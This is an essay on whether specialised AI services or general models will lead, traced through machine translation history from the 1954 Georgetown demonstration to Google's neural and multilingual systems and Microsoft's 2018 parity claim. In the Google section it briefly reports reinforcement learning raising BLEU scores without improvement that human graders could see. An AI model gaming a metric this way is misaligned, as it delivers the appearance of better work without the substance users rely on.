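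Translation systems gained this knowledge gradually. In August 2017, Uszkoreit's *Transformer* described a Google network trained to translate English into French. It chose the right French pronoun for "it" in "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", and also when "tired" was changed to "wide" and "it" meant the street. Google Translate at the time didn't get both right. These sentences are easier than the ones about the trophy and the suitcase, because streets don't get tired, but a network trained only for translation had learned to connect the pronoun with the right noun.

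Task-specific training left such networks weak at common sense. Jie He and colleagues (2020), in *The Box is in the Pen*, built a test of common sense in translation, named after Bar-Hillel's sentence. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) reprints some of the Chinese examples. In one, an army "eats up" an enemy division, and the correct translation is "destroys". Another concerns aid after an earthquake in China, and the grammar doesn't show whether China gave or received it. The neural translators tested reasoned correctly in 60.1 per cent of cases and scored only 31 per cent for consistency. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, found that translators did better on common sense when developers added knowledge from pretraining, which is earlier training on broad text.

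Training on general text also greatly improved results on the Winograd schemas. When researchers ran the challenge as a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In November 2019 a language model trained on general text and then fine-tuned on similar problems scored 90.1 per cent on a standard set of 273 schemas. Hofstadter's friend was closer to the truth about data than Hofstadter, though general text helped more than additional pairs of translated sentences did.

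Kocijan and colleagues don't accept that these systems have common sense. Their judgement carries some weight because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped design the challenge and had hoped it would measure understanding. They quote a 2011 email to Davis in which Hofstadter predicted that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding, and they conclude that he was right.

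If the programs can resolve the pronouns, the case for general intelligence gets weaker. If they do it without common sense, then neither resolving the pronouns nor choosing between *il* and *elle* requires it. If they do have common sense, then machines can acquire it from text, contrary to what Bar-Hillel thought. A sceptic can still say that the programs rely on tricks that work on a fixed set of test sentences but fail on unusual ones, where a real understanding of the world would succeed. That may be so, but it is a prediction about error rates, which people can check by grading translations.

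### General methods and general systems

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over seventy years of AI research, building researchers' knowledge into programs helped at first, but programs that relied on search or learning overtook those programs as computing got cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

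In each of Sutton's examples, people used a general method to build a system for one task. The 1997 chess program played only chess and ran on special hardware, and the speech recognisers only recognised speech. Drexler expects developers to build services in the same way. The examples therefore don't support reading Sutton's argument as a prediction that general AI systems will overtake specialised ones.

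Sutton's essay does count against services that depend on hand-written rules and facts. He and Bar-Hillel both think that what a mind contains is far too complicated to write down, but Bar-Hillel concluded that machines would have to do without it, and Sutton that they should learn it. Bar-Hillel also warned researchers in 1960 against expecting too much from statistics, but most of the later progress came from statistical methods.

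### Ngo's objections to separate services

Sutton's lesson may also apply to the boundaries between services, if people draw them. Ngo (2019) makes this objection to Drexler's model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, arguing that end-to-end training was already beating systems whose parts people had specified, because we don't understand our own thinking well enough to divide it up efficiently. Drexler's model requires each service to perform a known task. Ngo says that if any useful piece of computation counted as a service, we could call each lobe of the brain a service too.

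Ngo also doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. This is a good objection to a large collection of weak services, but a weaker one to a translation service that can read the whole document and write the whole translation itself. Ngo is also sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. He thought one way this might happen was for deep learning to do well wherever there was plenty of data, without learning to reason in general ways. A service might then imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding the law as they do.

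Ngo's argument about shared abilities bears more directly on translation. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services also need similar faculties, Ngo expects merging them into one system to be more efficient, especially if that system can pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. Translators do meet new things at work, as Hofstadter did with the emperor's aide. He solved that problem with a web search, which a translation service could also run, but a profession whose methods changed every month would be harder for a fixed service to handle.

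The efficiency argument is that one system for many tasks costs less than a separate service for each, because the abilities they all need are built only once. If those abilities cost K to build and preparing a system for one task costs a further s, then building n services from scratch costs n(K + s). Building one system for all n tasks costs K + ns, which saves (n − 1)K. If K is a thousand times s and there are a hundred tasks, the separate services cost about 91 times as much.

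The whole saving comes from incurring K only once. Developers who build the shared abilities once and copy them into a hundred services also incur K + ns, even if each service does only one job for its users. Ngo's argument is therefore strong against building every specialist from scratch, but it doesn't show that the translation system must also do the other ninety-nine jobs.

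## The case for general models adapted into services

A company can train a single foundation model and adapt a copy of it to each service, so that it builds shared abilities only once. A translator made this way has a narrow function but broad knowledge and training. People who expect AI to develop like this agree with Drexler that we will mostly use services, and with Drexler's critics that good services start from something general. Barnett (2023) made the economic case for this view in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*.

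### The cost of a shared base

Barnett took Drexler's report to describe a future in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as the task allows, though Drexler may not have intended this. Automation would then spread gradually from the tasks that are cheapest to automate to the most expensive. Barnett thinks training a new model for each task might have made sense in 2018, when most training budgets were tiny, but would be extremely wasteful when training a model to perform adequately takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

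In his hypothetical example, it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. Alternatively, a developer can build a general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 billion.

Let F be the cost of the base, a the cost of adapting it to one task, and c the cost of training for one task from scratch. For n tasks, separate training costs nc and the shared base costs F + na. If c is greater than a, the shared base is cheaper when

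n > F / (c − a).

In Barnett's figures, a shared base costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task, while a separate system for each task costs $1 trillion. One task costs $1 trillion either way, and the shared base is cheaper from the second task on. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate systems but $1.009 trillion with a shared base.

The break-even point is one task because Barnett's c equals F + a. In effect, he assumes that anyone who trains a translator from scratch must pay for everything the general model can do. This is close to Bar-Hillel's view of translation, stated in terms of cost. If a good translator needs only part of that ability, c is much smaller. The table keeps the base at $999 billion and varies the other two costs, all in billions of dollars.

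| Adapting to one task (a) | One task from scratch (c) | Shared base is cheaper from | Ten tasks, trained separately | Ten tasks, shared base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 tasks | 10,000 | 1,009 |
| 1 | 50 | 21 tasks | 500 | 1,009 |
| 950 | 1,000 | 20 tasks | 10,000 | 10,499 |
| 1 | 0.9 | Never | 9 | 1,009 |

Training a separate model for each task takes less total work if the tasks are easy to learn alone, or if adapting a shared base model takes nearly as much work as training from scratch, unless many tasks share the base.

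Where translation falls in this table depends on the quality required. Google trained its 2016 translators on parallel text without a general model, so c was affordable for translation of that standard. For better translation, c may be far higher, or narrow training may fail altogether, as it did in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. Adaptation can also be expensive, as Tencent's extensive further training shows. But a company that reuses a base someone else has published doesn't pay F, so adapting that base is cheaper from the first task if a is less than c.

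In Barnett's example, a shared base also makes automation spread faster. With $1 trillion a year to spend, training a separate model for each task would automate one task every year, while a shared base would automate one task in the first year and a thousand in the second. Barnett therefore expects one big "lump" of innovation, which puts him at odds with the economist Robin Hanson. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson (2019) doubts that one AI system could suddenly leap ahead, because innovation is rarely that lumpy. Barnett grants that the lump may be less sudden than his example implies, because generality comes by degrees. He guesses that training compute must grow by five to ten orders of magnitude to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything people do.

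### Why anyone would still specialise

A general model can translate without adaptation, but Barnett argues that developers will still specialise it to reduce the cost of each use. Generalist models cost more to run, so after fine-tuning a model for a task, developers will want to compress it as far as they can while keeping its performance acceptable. If, hypothetically, compressing a translator cost $1 million and saved one cent a page, the developer would recover the cost after 100 million pages. A popular web service would reach that volume quickly, but a law firm probably never would.

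How far to compress a general model depends on the job. Barnett thinks a chief executive plausibly benefits from extreme generality, well beyond the human level, so it wouldn't make sense to give any of it up to reduce computing. He thinks acceptable translation plausibly takes far less computing. A chief executive also makes relatively few decisions, some of them extremely valuable, while a translation service handles a huge number of pages, most of them worth very little, though translating treaties is more like the chief executive's work.

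Barnett argues only that a small translator can be "acceptable," not that it will equal the best general model. Even if he is right, the most capable general model could still produce the best translations for anyone willing to pay.

A freshly adapted translator keeps most of the base model's knowledge. If its developers then compress it by cutting whatever translation doesn't need, it becomes narrower in knowledge as well as in task, as Drexler expected of strong optimisation.

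### A few companies underneath

Barnett expects the many specialised services to depend on a few companies that make the best foundation models. Training a leading model has a very large fixed cost, and he thinks a company a hundredfold behind the leader would have effectively no market share. Services built on the same few models could also have the same faults.

Drexler had not ruled out concentration. In 2019 he wrote that automated AI research was compatible with both centralised and decentralised development, and that proprietary tools could put some competitors far ahead of others. A commenter on Barnett's post remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building. Barnett replied that CAIS allows such concentration but foundation models make it nearly certain.

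"Nearly certain" looks too strong, because the cost argument doesn't show who will own the base model or the service. *Will models fine-tuned to particular domains start consistently outperforming frontier models?* (Carrigan 2026) discusses a model that the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned on how Bridgewater's managers work. Carrigan is persuaded by Nick Srnicek's argument that AI companies pursue AGI in search of a product that won't need fine-tuning. But he thinks that if fine-tuned models with openly published weights can outperform frontier models, this overturns the economics of those companies. Barnett's arithmetic would still hold, since somebody has to pay for a base model, but his forecast about market share would fail, because a company could lag in general ability and still win the customers for a particular service.

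According to Hanson's summary of the large economic literature on why firms grow, firms do better to produce in-house whatever they must coordinate closely with their main business or can't easily specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. A customer can specify a translation fairly easily, so independent translation companies might do well using base models they buy or download.

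### What Drexler changed in 2023

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his 2019 report section by section. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after the report came out. Drexler wrote that the technology had since "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", though he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well.

Drexler had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology was translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. In 2019 he had doubted that this would work, writing that "generality is a challenge, not a default". Transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another, was difficult even between similar games, so he saw no compelling advantage in training a single undifferentiated system on radically different tasks.

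Drexler's report already contained part of the shared-base view. He noted that developers can spread the cost of training over every copy of a system, and suggested that when no existing service fits a task, they could fine-tune one that nearly fits. But his example of sharing costs was a fleet of self-driving cars, which all do the same job. Barnett's argument depends on sharing between services that do different jobs, which requires much more transfer between tasks than Drexler expected in 2019.

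Drexler nevertheless argued that the new models supported his position: "Generality facilitates specialization." A model with broad knowledge needs only some further training, or just a suitable prompt, to take on a focused role. This adaptation makes the model better at the task, cheaper and more reliable. He cited *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), whose method produced task-specific models that outperformed much larger language models.

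In 2019, Drexler argued that a single AGI agent only looks simpler than a collection of services. Its designers would need every capability in the collection and would also have to fit them all into one system, which nobody had explained how to do. Developers of language models later went a long way towards showing how, by training one network to predict text and getting a wide range of abilities that they had not built one at a time. Drexler conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his argument. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. The case for specialised models therefore depends more on cost and on the gains from adaptation.

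### Does the shared base vindicate CAIS or replace it?

Barnett's readers argued about this in the comments on his post. One wrote that Drexler had depicted a modular world, in which people combine services as they combine products and businesses today, and that AI had not developed that way: "Instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models." The commenter argued that millions of copies of GPT-4 were not millions of AIs in any important sense, because they had the same memories and largely the same values.

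Barnett agreed that the copying counts against Drexler, but said GPT-4 was "just a bounded service, which is exactly what Drexler was talking about". The commenter answered that OpenAI sold it as a service for business reasons and that models were becoming more like agents, which has since proved true. Barnett also thought that AI could still become modular under pressure to specialise, since human workers divide up their labour even though they can do many things. He thinks foundation models update CAIS rather than contradict it.

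In his account of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Drexler claimed that a system can combine broad knowledge with a narrow job, and translation systems built on language models do this. He also expected much of the breadth to come from training specialists in parallel. That part of the theory is outdated, because a foundation model now learns chemistry, law and French in the same training run.

Drexler equates comprehensive services with general intelligence. This is true by definition, so events can't confirm it. A 2025 article by Drexler in *AI Prospects* is subtitled "In the emerging AI ecosystem, even being a generalist becomes a specialized role." If a generalist counts as a kind of specialist, the success of generalists can't be evidence against specialisation.

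Another commenter warned against judging forecasters by lists of what they got right and wrong without comparing them with rival forecasters. Barnett agreed and added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score. Translation is a specific enough task that some predictions about it can be scored.

### What each view predicts about translation

If Drexler and Goldfeder et al. are right, specialised translators should stay ahead as general models improve. Knowledge of the world should help a translator, but training in unrelated skills should add nothing or even do harm.

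Those who think the best work requires general intelligence expect specialized systems to lead at first and general systems to overtake them. Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected services to arrive before AGI because they need less computing power, but expected a single AGI agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. If this is right, translation should improve with general ability, even in models that nobody tuned for the task. Specialized systems should fall furthest behind on texts that require inference or unusual knowledge.

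On the shared-base view, the biggest advances should come from better foundation models, and an adapted model should translate better than its base. A specialist model built on an old base may still translate worse than a newer general model until its developers rebuild it on a better base.

| Question | Specialised services | General intelligence | Shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improves translation most? | Work on translation and on the knowledge it needs | Greater general ability | Better foundation models, followed by adaptation |
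| Can a model trained only on parallel text keep up? | Perhaps, if the texts are broad enough | No | No |
| Which system is best with no limit on cost? | A specialist | The most capable generalist | Either the strongest base or a model adapted from it |
| Which is best on a small budget? | A specialist, by a clear margin | Eventually a generalist | A small adapted or distilled model |

Comparing whole systems can't fully separate these views. If a new generalist beats every specialist, that may be because nobody has yet adapted a model that strong. It is more informative to compare a base model with an adapted version of the same size. If adaptation doesn't improve the translations, there is little reason to specialise except to shrink the model. If a small adapted model equals a far larger generalist even on difficult texts, translation requires general ability during training but not much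 of it in use. If a translator trained only on parallel text matched both, that would refute both the shared-base view and the view that translation takes general intelligence.

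## What made machine translation better, 1954 to 2022

The history of machine translation provides a first check on these predictions. Between 1954 and 2022, programs progressed from translating a few dozen prepared chemistry sentences to translating news articles well enough that some graders scored the results as highly as a professional's work. Whether they improved by becoming more specialised or less depends on what "narrow" means.

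### Sixty sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences and a computer printed them in English. The demonstration made the front page of the New York Times. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown University, supplied six rules and a dictionary of 250 stems and endings. The program translated a little over sixty sentences, mostly on organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

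Each dictionary entry held one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its code made the machine check the previous word's entry for another code, and the entry for *nauka* ("science") had the code that selected "of". Other codes reversed two words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general".

These codes worked because Garvin had fitted them to the sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the machine chose between them by a code on the noun before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears", because in the only sentence that paired him with this verb, he appears for work late in the morning. "Law" carried the code for "constitutes". If someone had added a sentence in which Vladimir constituted a threat, the machine would have chosen the wrong verb. The sentences also contained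 no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins thinks the program could have handled many more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, but that nobody could have extended it to general text.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, was more hopeful. He predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three" years, and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had about 40 dictionary items for every rule, so Dostert expected each rule to cover about five times as many words as the vocabulary grew, but the number of rules multiplied instead.

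### What ten years of funding bought

In October 1963 the American agencies funding this research asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them. The Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. By the time it reported, the government had spent about $20 million on the research in ten years. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had produced useful machine translations of general scientific text without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

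ALPAC printed samples from four programs that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One program listed alternatives for words it could not resolve, and rendered one of the plants aboard the spacecraft as "onion/bow". Another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". ALPAC compared these samples with the 1954 sentences and remarked that the 1954 sentences were easier to read, as one would expect if the early success had come from choosing the text.

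In a reading test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Human editing narrowed these gaps to 3, 11 and 13 per cent respectively, but eliminated the cost savings. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. Another government service charged $16 per thousand English words, and experts judged its translations to be better.

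ALPAC saw no shortage of translators that machines needed to fill. It recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, and practical ways to make human translation faster and cheaper. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that the agencies had already been growing pessimistic and cutting budgets for four or five years, though people often blame ALPAC for the collapse of American funding.

The experts who advised ALPAC said that a human translator needs, in order of importance, good knowledge of the target language, comprehension of the subject, and knowledge of the source language. The programs of the 1960s had dictionaries and some grammar but almost no comprehension of any subject. Victor Yngve of MIT said that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that translation would be adequate only when the machine could understand the text, much as Bar-Hillel had argued. Another possible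 remedy was to find texts that could be translated with very little understanding.

### METEO and the language of weather

By 1973 a research group at the Université de Montréal had an experimental English–French system that could handle most of the complexities of English sentences. *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* (Kittredge, 1981) reports that the system's grammar was still incomplete but already so large that no computer could load the whole program into working memory. So the group looked for an easier kind of text, and a government translator suggested weather bulletins.

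Canadian forecasters wrote sentences such as "Rain today ending late this afternoon." They used few words, almost no tensed verbs, and only five basic types of sentence. The most complex type had an atmospheric condition, a change in the condition, a place and a time, usually in that order, and only the condition was required. The group's program, METEO, looked up each word and found its category, so that "snow" counted as an atmospheric condition. It then built a tree with the condition at its centre, put the words into French order and made the adjectives agree.

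METEO translated a sentence only if its dictionary contained every word and its grammar covered every construction. It passed all other sentences to a human translator. Most of the rejected sentences contained typing or formatting errors. A few came from forecasters who had dropped the telegraphic style in an emergency, as when one in Winnipeg told people to "be on the lookout" for severe weather. Less than 1 per cent of a typical text was unusual in this way, and Kittredge explains that covering it would have made the program far larger without ensuring a good translation.

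METEO went into daily service in May 1977. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that the system received about 11,000 words a day and translated 80 per cent of them without human help, for three or four Canadian cents a word in computing costs. Macklovitch (1984) also puts the daily volume at just over 11,000 words. Kittredge puts it at 30,000, but the lower figure fits Thouin's yearly total of 3 to 3.5 million translated words. Before METEO, few translators could stand the repetitive work for more than six months, but afterwards nearly all stayed for years.

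This is the clearest success of a system that was narrow in every sense. Bar-Hillel's problem hardly arose, because weather forecasts contain few ambiguous words that take general knowledge to interpret.

The same group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, and the results show how much METEO's success depended on its subject. The new system, AVIATION, needed facts about aircraft to choose the right words. For example, it had to translate "replace" as *remplacer* when mechanics swap a part for a new one, but as *remettre en place* when they put the same part back. Linguists therefore labelled "filter", but not "wing", as an easily replaceable part in the dictionary. Kittredge says a thousand entries of this kind could take a linguist several months, and the manuals used tens of thousands of terms. At three months per thousand, 30,000 terms would take one linguist seven and a half years.

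In an independent test, AVIATION translated somewhat more than half of the text. Human revisers took at least twice as long to correct its output as to correct a human first draft. Including revision, machine translation cost over 18 cents a word and human translation 14.5 cents. Kittredge points out that AVIATION was a prototype and that its makers knew how to fix most of its errors. Even so, covering a modestly wider subject had turned a saving into a loss, because people had to enter each additional piece of knowledge by hand.

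METEO didn't transfer even to American weather forecasts. For the 1996 Olympic Games in Atlanta, its developer built a separate version for forecasts from the south-eastern United States and revised its language rules nine times during the Games. This version translated 306,000 words in just over two weeks, and its makers put its success rate at 93.2 per cent. In *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, Chandioux and Grimaila (1996) say that a dedicated system fits its task very well but can't be reused for another. They didn't think the approach was appropriate for most translation work.

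### Learning from Parliament

Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried translating without the linguists' rules. They borrowed statistical methods from speech recognition and took their examples from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law are published in both English and French. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, extracted about three million pairs of sentences from these records.

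Suppose the program has a French sentence f and wants the most probable English translation e. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e | f) = P(e) · P(f | e) / P(f).

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose

ê = the e that maximises P(e) · P(f | e).

The first factor, the language model, is high when e is something people are likely to write in English. The second, the translation model, is high when e accounts for the words of the French sentence. The following example compares three candidate translations of *la porte rouge*, using invented probabilities.

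| Candidate e | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the red door | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| the door red | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| the red carpet | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The translation model gives a slightly higher score to "the door red", which follows the French word order. The language model gives its highest score to "the red carpet", a common phrase in English. Only "the red door" scores well on both, and its combined score is more than two thousand times that of either alternative.

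The IBM researchers' program estimated these probabilities from pairs of English and French sentences. It started with every French word equally likely to translate any English word. It then worked out which words probably matched in each pair, recalculated the probabilities from those matches, and repeated the process. If "The door is red" is paired with *La porte est rouge*, the program at first treats *porte* as a possible translation of "red". Other sentences contain "red" without *porte*, so the probability of that translation falls with each round.

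The program learned usage specific to parliament, where its sentences came from. It gave a probability of 0.992 that the French for "hear" is *bravo*, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" when French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" A dictionary would have avoided this mistake but would not have recorded the parliamentary usage behind it.

The first results were modest. With an English vocabulary of 1,000 words, the program translated 73 new sentences. It gave a reasonable translation of 48 per cent of them and reproduced the official translation of four. Correcting the whole output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the official translations from scratch.

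Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues set out the method in full three years later in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*. The method's only linguistic rules were for dividing text into words and sentences. The researchers admitted that this was a drawback, because the program treated "eat" and "ate" as unrelated words. It also had to learn each of the 39 forms of the French verb *manger* separately, although only 13 of them occurred in nearly 29 million words of French. They hoped to bring grammar back within the statistical framework.

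They also conceded that their equation was a fanciful picture of a human translator, who first understands the French and then expresses its meaning in English. But they regarded the issue as "not a philosophical one, but an empirical one", which was whether anyone could estimate the two probabilities well enough to get acceptable translations. This let them set aside the argument about understanding without settling it.

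The statistical method was much more general than METEO's rules, because anyone with enough parallel text could apply it to another pair of languages. Brown and colleagues joked that IBM would have been working on Chinese and Spanish if speakers of those languages had settled Canada. Each resulting system still translated only its own pair and had little knowledge of the world. IBM's 1990 language model predicted each word from the one before it, so it could pick up facts only if they showed in neighbouring words. Both Drexler and Sutton describe this kind of progress, in which a general method is used to build narrow systems.

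### Google's neural translator

Later statistical systems translated phrases instead of single words, and Google was using one of these when it introduced a neural replacement in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) describes a network with three parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A decoder writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism gives each source vector a weight, so that the decoder can draw mostly on the part of the sentence it is translating.

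If X is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, … are the pieces of the translation, the network estimates

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) · P(y₂ | y₁, X) · P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) · …

A neural decoder can base each word it chooses on the whole source sentence and on everything it has written so far. Brown and colleagues explain that IBM's researchers decided against estimating P(e | f) directly like this because their translation models spread most of their probability over jumbled strings of words, so they needed a separate language model to pick out real sentences. A neural decoder learns to write fluent sentences and to follow the source at the same time.

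Earlier neural translators had usually been less accurate than phrase-based systems when both were trained on very large collections of text. They were slow, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left out part of the sentence. Google's engineers increased the speed by using special chips and less precise arithmetic. They split rare words into common pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud", and made the search favour translations that covered the whole source sentence.

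Human graders compared the new system with Google's phrase-based one on translation between English and each of French, Spanish and Chinese. The new system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average. That is a large improvement, but the test used isolated, simple sentences, where the kind of problem Bar-Hillel described is least likely to come up. Wu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to raise the system's BLEU score. The score rose, but human graders saw no corresponding improvement, an early case of metric interference.

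The same design worked for many language pairs without adjustment, so the method was again more general than before. But the training had become narrower in one respect, since IBM could train its language model on any English text, whereas Google's network learned from sentences paired with their translations. The advance of 2016 came from a better way of learning from this parallel text, not from training on a broader range of text.

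### One network for many languages

Google could translate between more than 100 languages. With a separate model for each direction, it would in theory have needed about 10,000 models, or more than 200 if every translation went into or out of English. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) described a simple alternative in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They put a marker in front of each source sentence to show the target language, mixed the training examples for all the languages together, and kept the network's design the same. The twelve-pair network that Drexler cited worked this way.

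Johnson and colleagues ran something close to a controlled test of specialisation. They compared specialist models, each trained on one language pair, with multilingual models, which are generalists within translation. In their basic experiments, both kinds had the same number of parameters, about 255 million when translating into English, so the multilingual model had less capacity for each pair. The table shows how the multilingual model's BLEU score differed from the single-pair model's in some of these experiments. "Balanced" means that the researchers repeated examples from the smaller collection until both languages had equal shares.

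| Translation | Trained together with | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| French to English, unbalanced | German to English | +1.27 |
| Portuguese to English, balanced | Spanish to English | +0.79 |
| Korean to English, balanced | Japanese to English | +0.05 |
| English to Spanish, balanced | English to Portuguese | +0.90 |
| English to German, balanced | English to French | +0.30 |
| English to French, balanced | English to German | −2.11 |
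| English to German, unbalanced | English to French | −2.06 |
| English to French, unbalanced | English to German | −0.79 |

The multilingual model scored higher in all eight comparisons into English, though a gain as small as 0.05 means little. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from seeing more English, since it learned to write English from both sets of examples. Translation out of English gave mixed results. In that direction, the decoder has to learn to write two languages with the capacity that the specialist model uses for one.

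The German and French results show why adding languages tends to help small languages and can hurt large ones. Training lowers the average error over all the examples, so a language with more examples has more influence on the shared parameters. In the unbalanced mixture, English–German had fewer examples and scored 2.06 points below its specialist model. When the researchers repeated those examples, it scored 0.30 points above the specialist, but English–French fell from 0.79 points below its own specialist to 2.11 below. Training on other languages can teach the network about sentences and meanings, which helps a language with little data. The network can learn most of this from a large language's own data, so adding other languages mainly reduces the capacity available for that language. Goldfeder and colleagues warn of this negative transfer, though they accept that positive transfer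 can occur between related tasks.

Unlike any single-pair model, the multilingual model could also translate between two languages it had not seen paired in training, which the researchers call zero-shot translation. After training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, it produced reasonable translations from Portuguese to Spanish.

Multilingual models later grew, and in 2022 Meta released one that covered 200 languages, many of which had far too little parallel text to train a good translator for that language alone. Without a model trained on other languages as well, those languages would have had hardly any usable machine translation.

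### The claim of human parity

In March 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. The system combined several Transformers, a type of neural network that Google had introduced the year before. It learned from text in a single language as well as from parallel text, so it could use the broader training data that had been available to IBM's language model.

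Microsoft's test set was about 2,000 sentences from WMT. Bilingual crowd workers looked at one sentence at a time and scored its translation from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. By that definition, the system reached parity with translations that Microsoft had commissioned from professionals.

Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators a human translation and Microsoft's translation of the same text, without saying which was which, and asked them to choose. Some comparisons used single sentences and others used whole articles.

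| Which was better? | Text shown | Machine | Tie | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the original | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Faithfulness to the original | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of the English | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of the English | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the translators judged faithfulness on single sentences, the machine's lead over the human version was not statistically significant, which is consistent with Microsoft's result. They significantly preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. A program that translates each sentence separately can call the same company by two names in one article, and a grader who sees only one sentence can't notice the inconsistency. The translators also preferred the quality of the English in the human version, whether they saw single sentences or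 whole articles.

Antonio Toral and three colleagues examined where the test sentences came from and who judged the translations. About half of the Chinese sentences in the test set were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the language it came from, so it is easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations beat Microsoft's. Toral's group also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human and machine translations apart. Some of the human translations had problems, which would have made parity easier to reach.

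Microsoft's result was real but narrower than the word "parity" suggests. Bilingual non-experts who read isolated sentences judged that a program trained only to translate had caught up with people. The gap reappeared when the judges were more skilled or could see more of the text. Keeping a company's name the same throughout a document requires a network to read more than one sentence at a time, which a translation-only network can do without general intelligence.

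### A wider base for the same job

From 1954 to 2022 the function of these systems hardly changed. Each took in text in one language and returned it in another, but the methods for building them became much more general. Garvin's codes worked for about sixty sentences, METEO's grammar for Canadian weather forecasts, IBM's procedure for any language pair with enough parallel text, and Google's for many languages in one network. The training data also broadened, from none to parliamentary debates and then to very large mixed collections in many languages, although the neural systems of 2016 partly reversed this by relying on parallel text.

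Systems that learned from more varied text overtook systems that people had fitted to a subject by hand, except where the texts themselves were narrow. METEO, which translated weather bulletins, was still in use in 1996, long after statistical translation had appeared, because a small set of rules suited the bulletins well. Outside such niches, this history counts against services that are narrow in knowledge or training.

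It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from breadth, because computing power and the amount of data grew at the same time. Brown and colleagues put the increase in computer speed between 1950 and 1990 alone at five orders of magnitude. Google's internal data collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public WMT ones, and Johnson and colleagues sometimes trained a model for three weeks on about 100 graphics processors. A specialist system with that much computing power and data might have improved nearly as much with narrower examples. The multilingual experiments are better evidence because they held the number of parameters fixed. In those experiments, breadth sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

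This history also can't show whether specialist systems can match general ones, because the comparisons included no general AI system. The programs were all translation systems, and the only general intelligences they were compared with were human translators. Their progress shows that specialist products could improve translation a long way, but not that they would stay ahead once a model trained for many kinds of work could also translate.

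## Whether specialised translators match general language models in quality

From 2023, researchers could compare translation systems with models that also write code and answer medical questions. The best independent evidence comes from WMT's human grading. Several of the organisers work for companies whose systems take part, so they have some stake in the results, but a vendor's tests of its own product are much weaker evidence.

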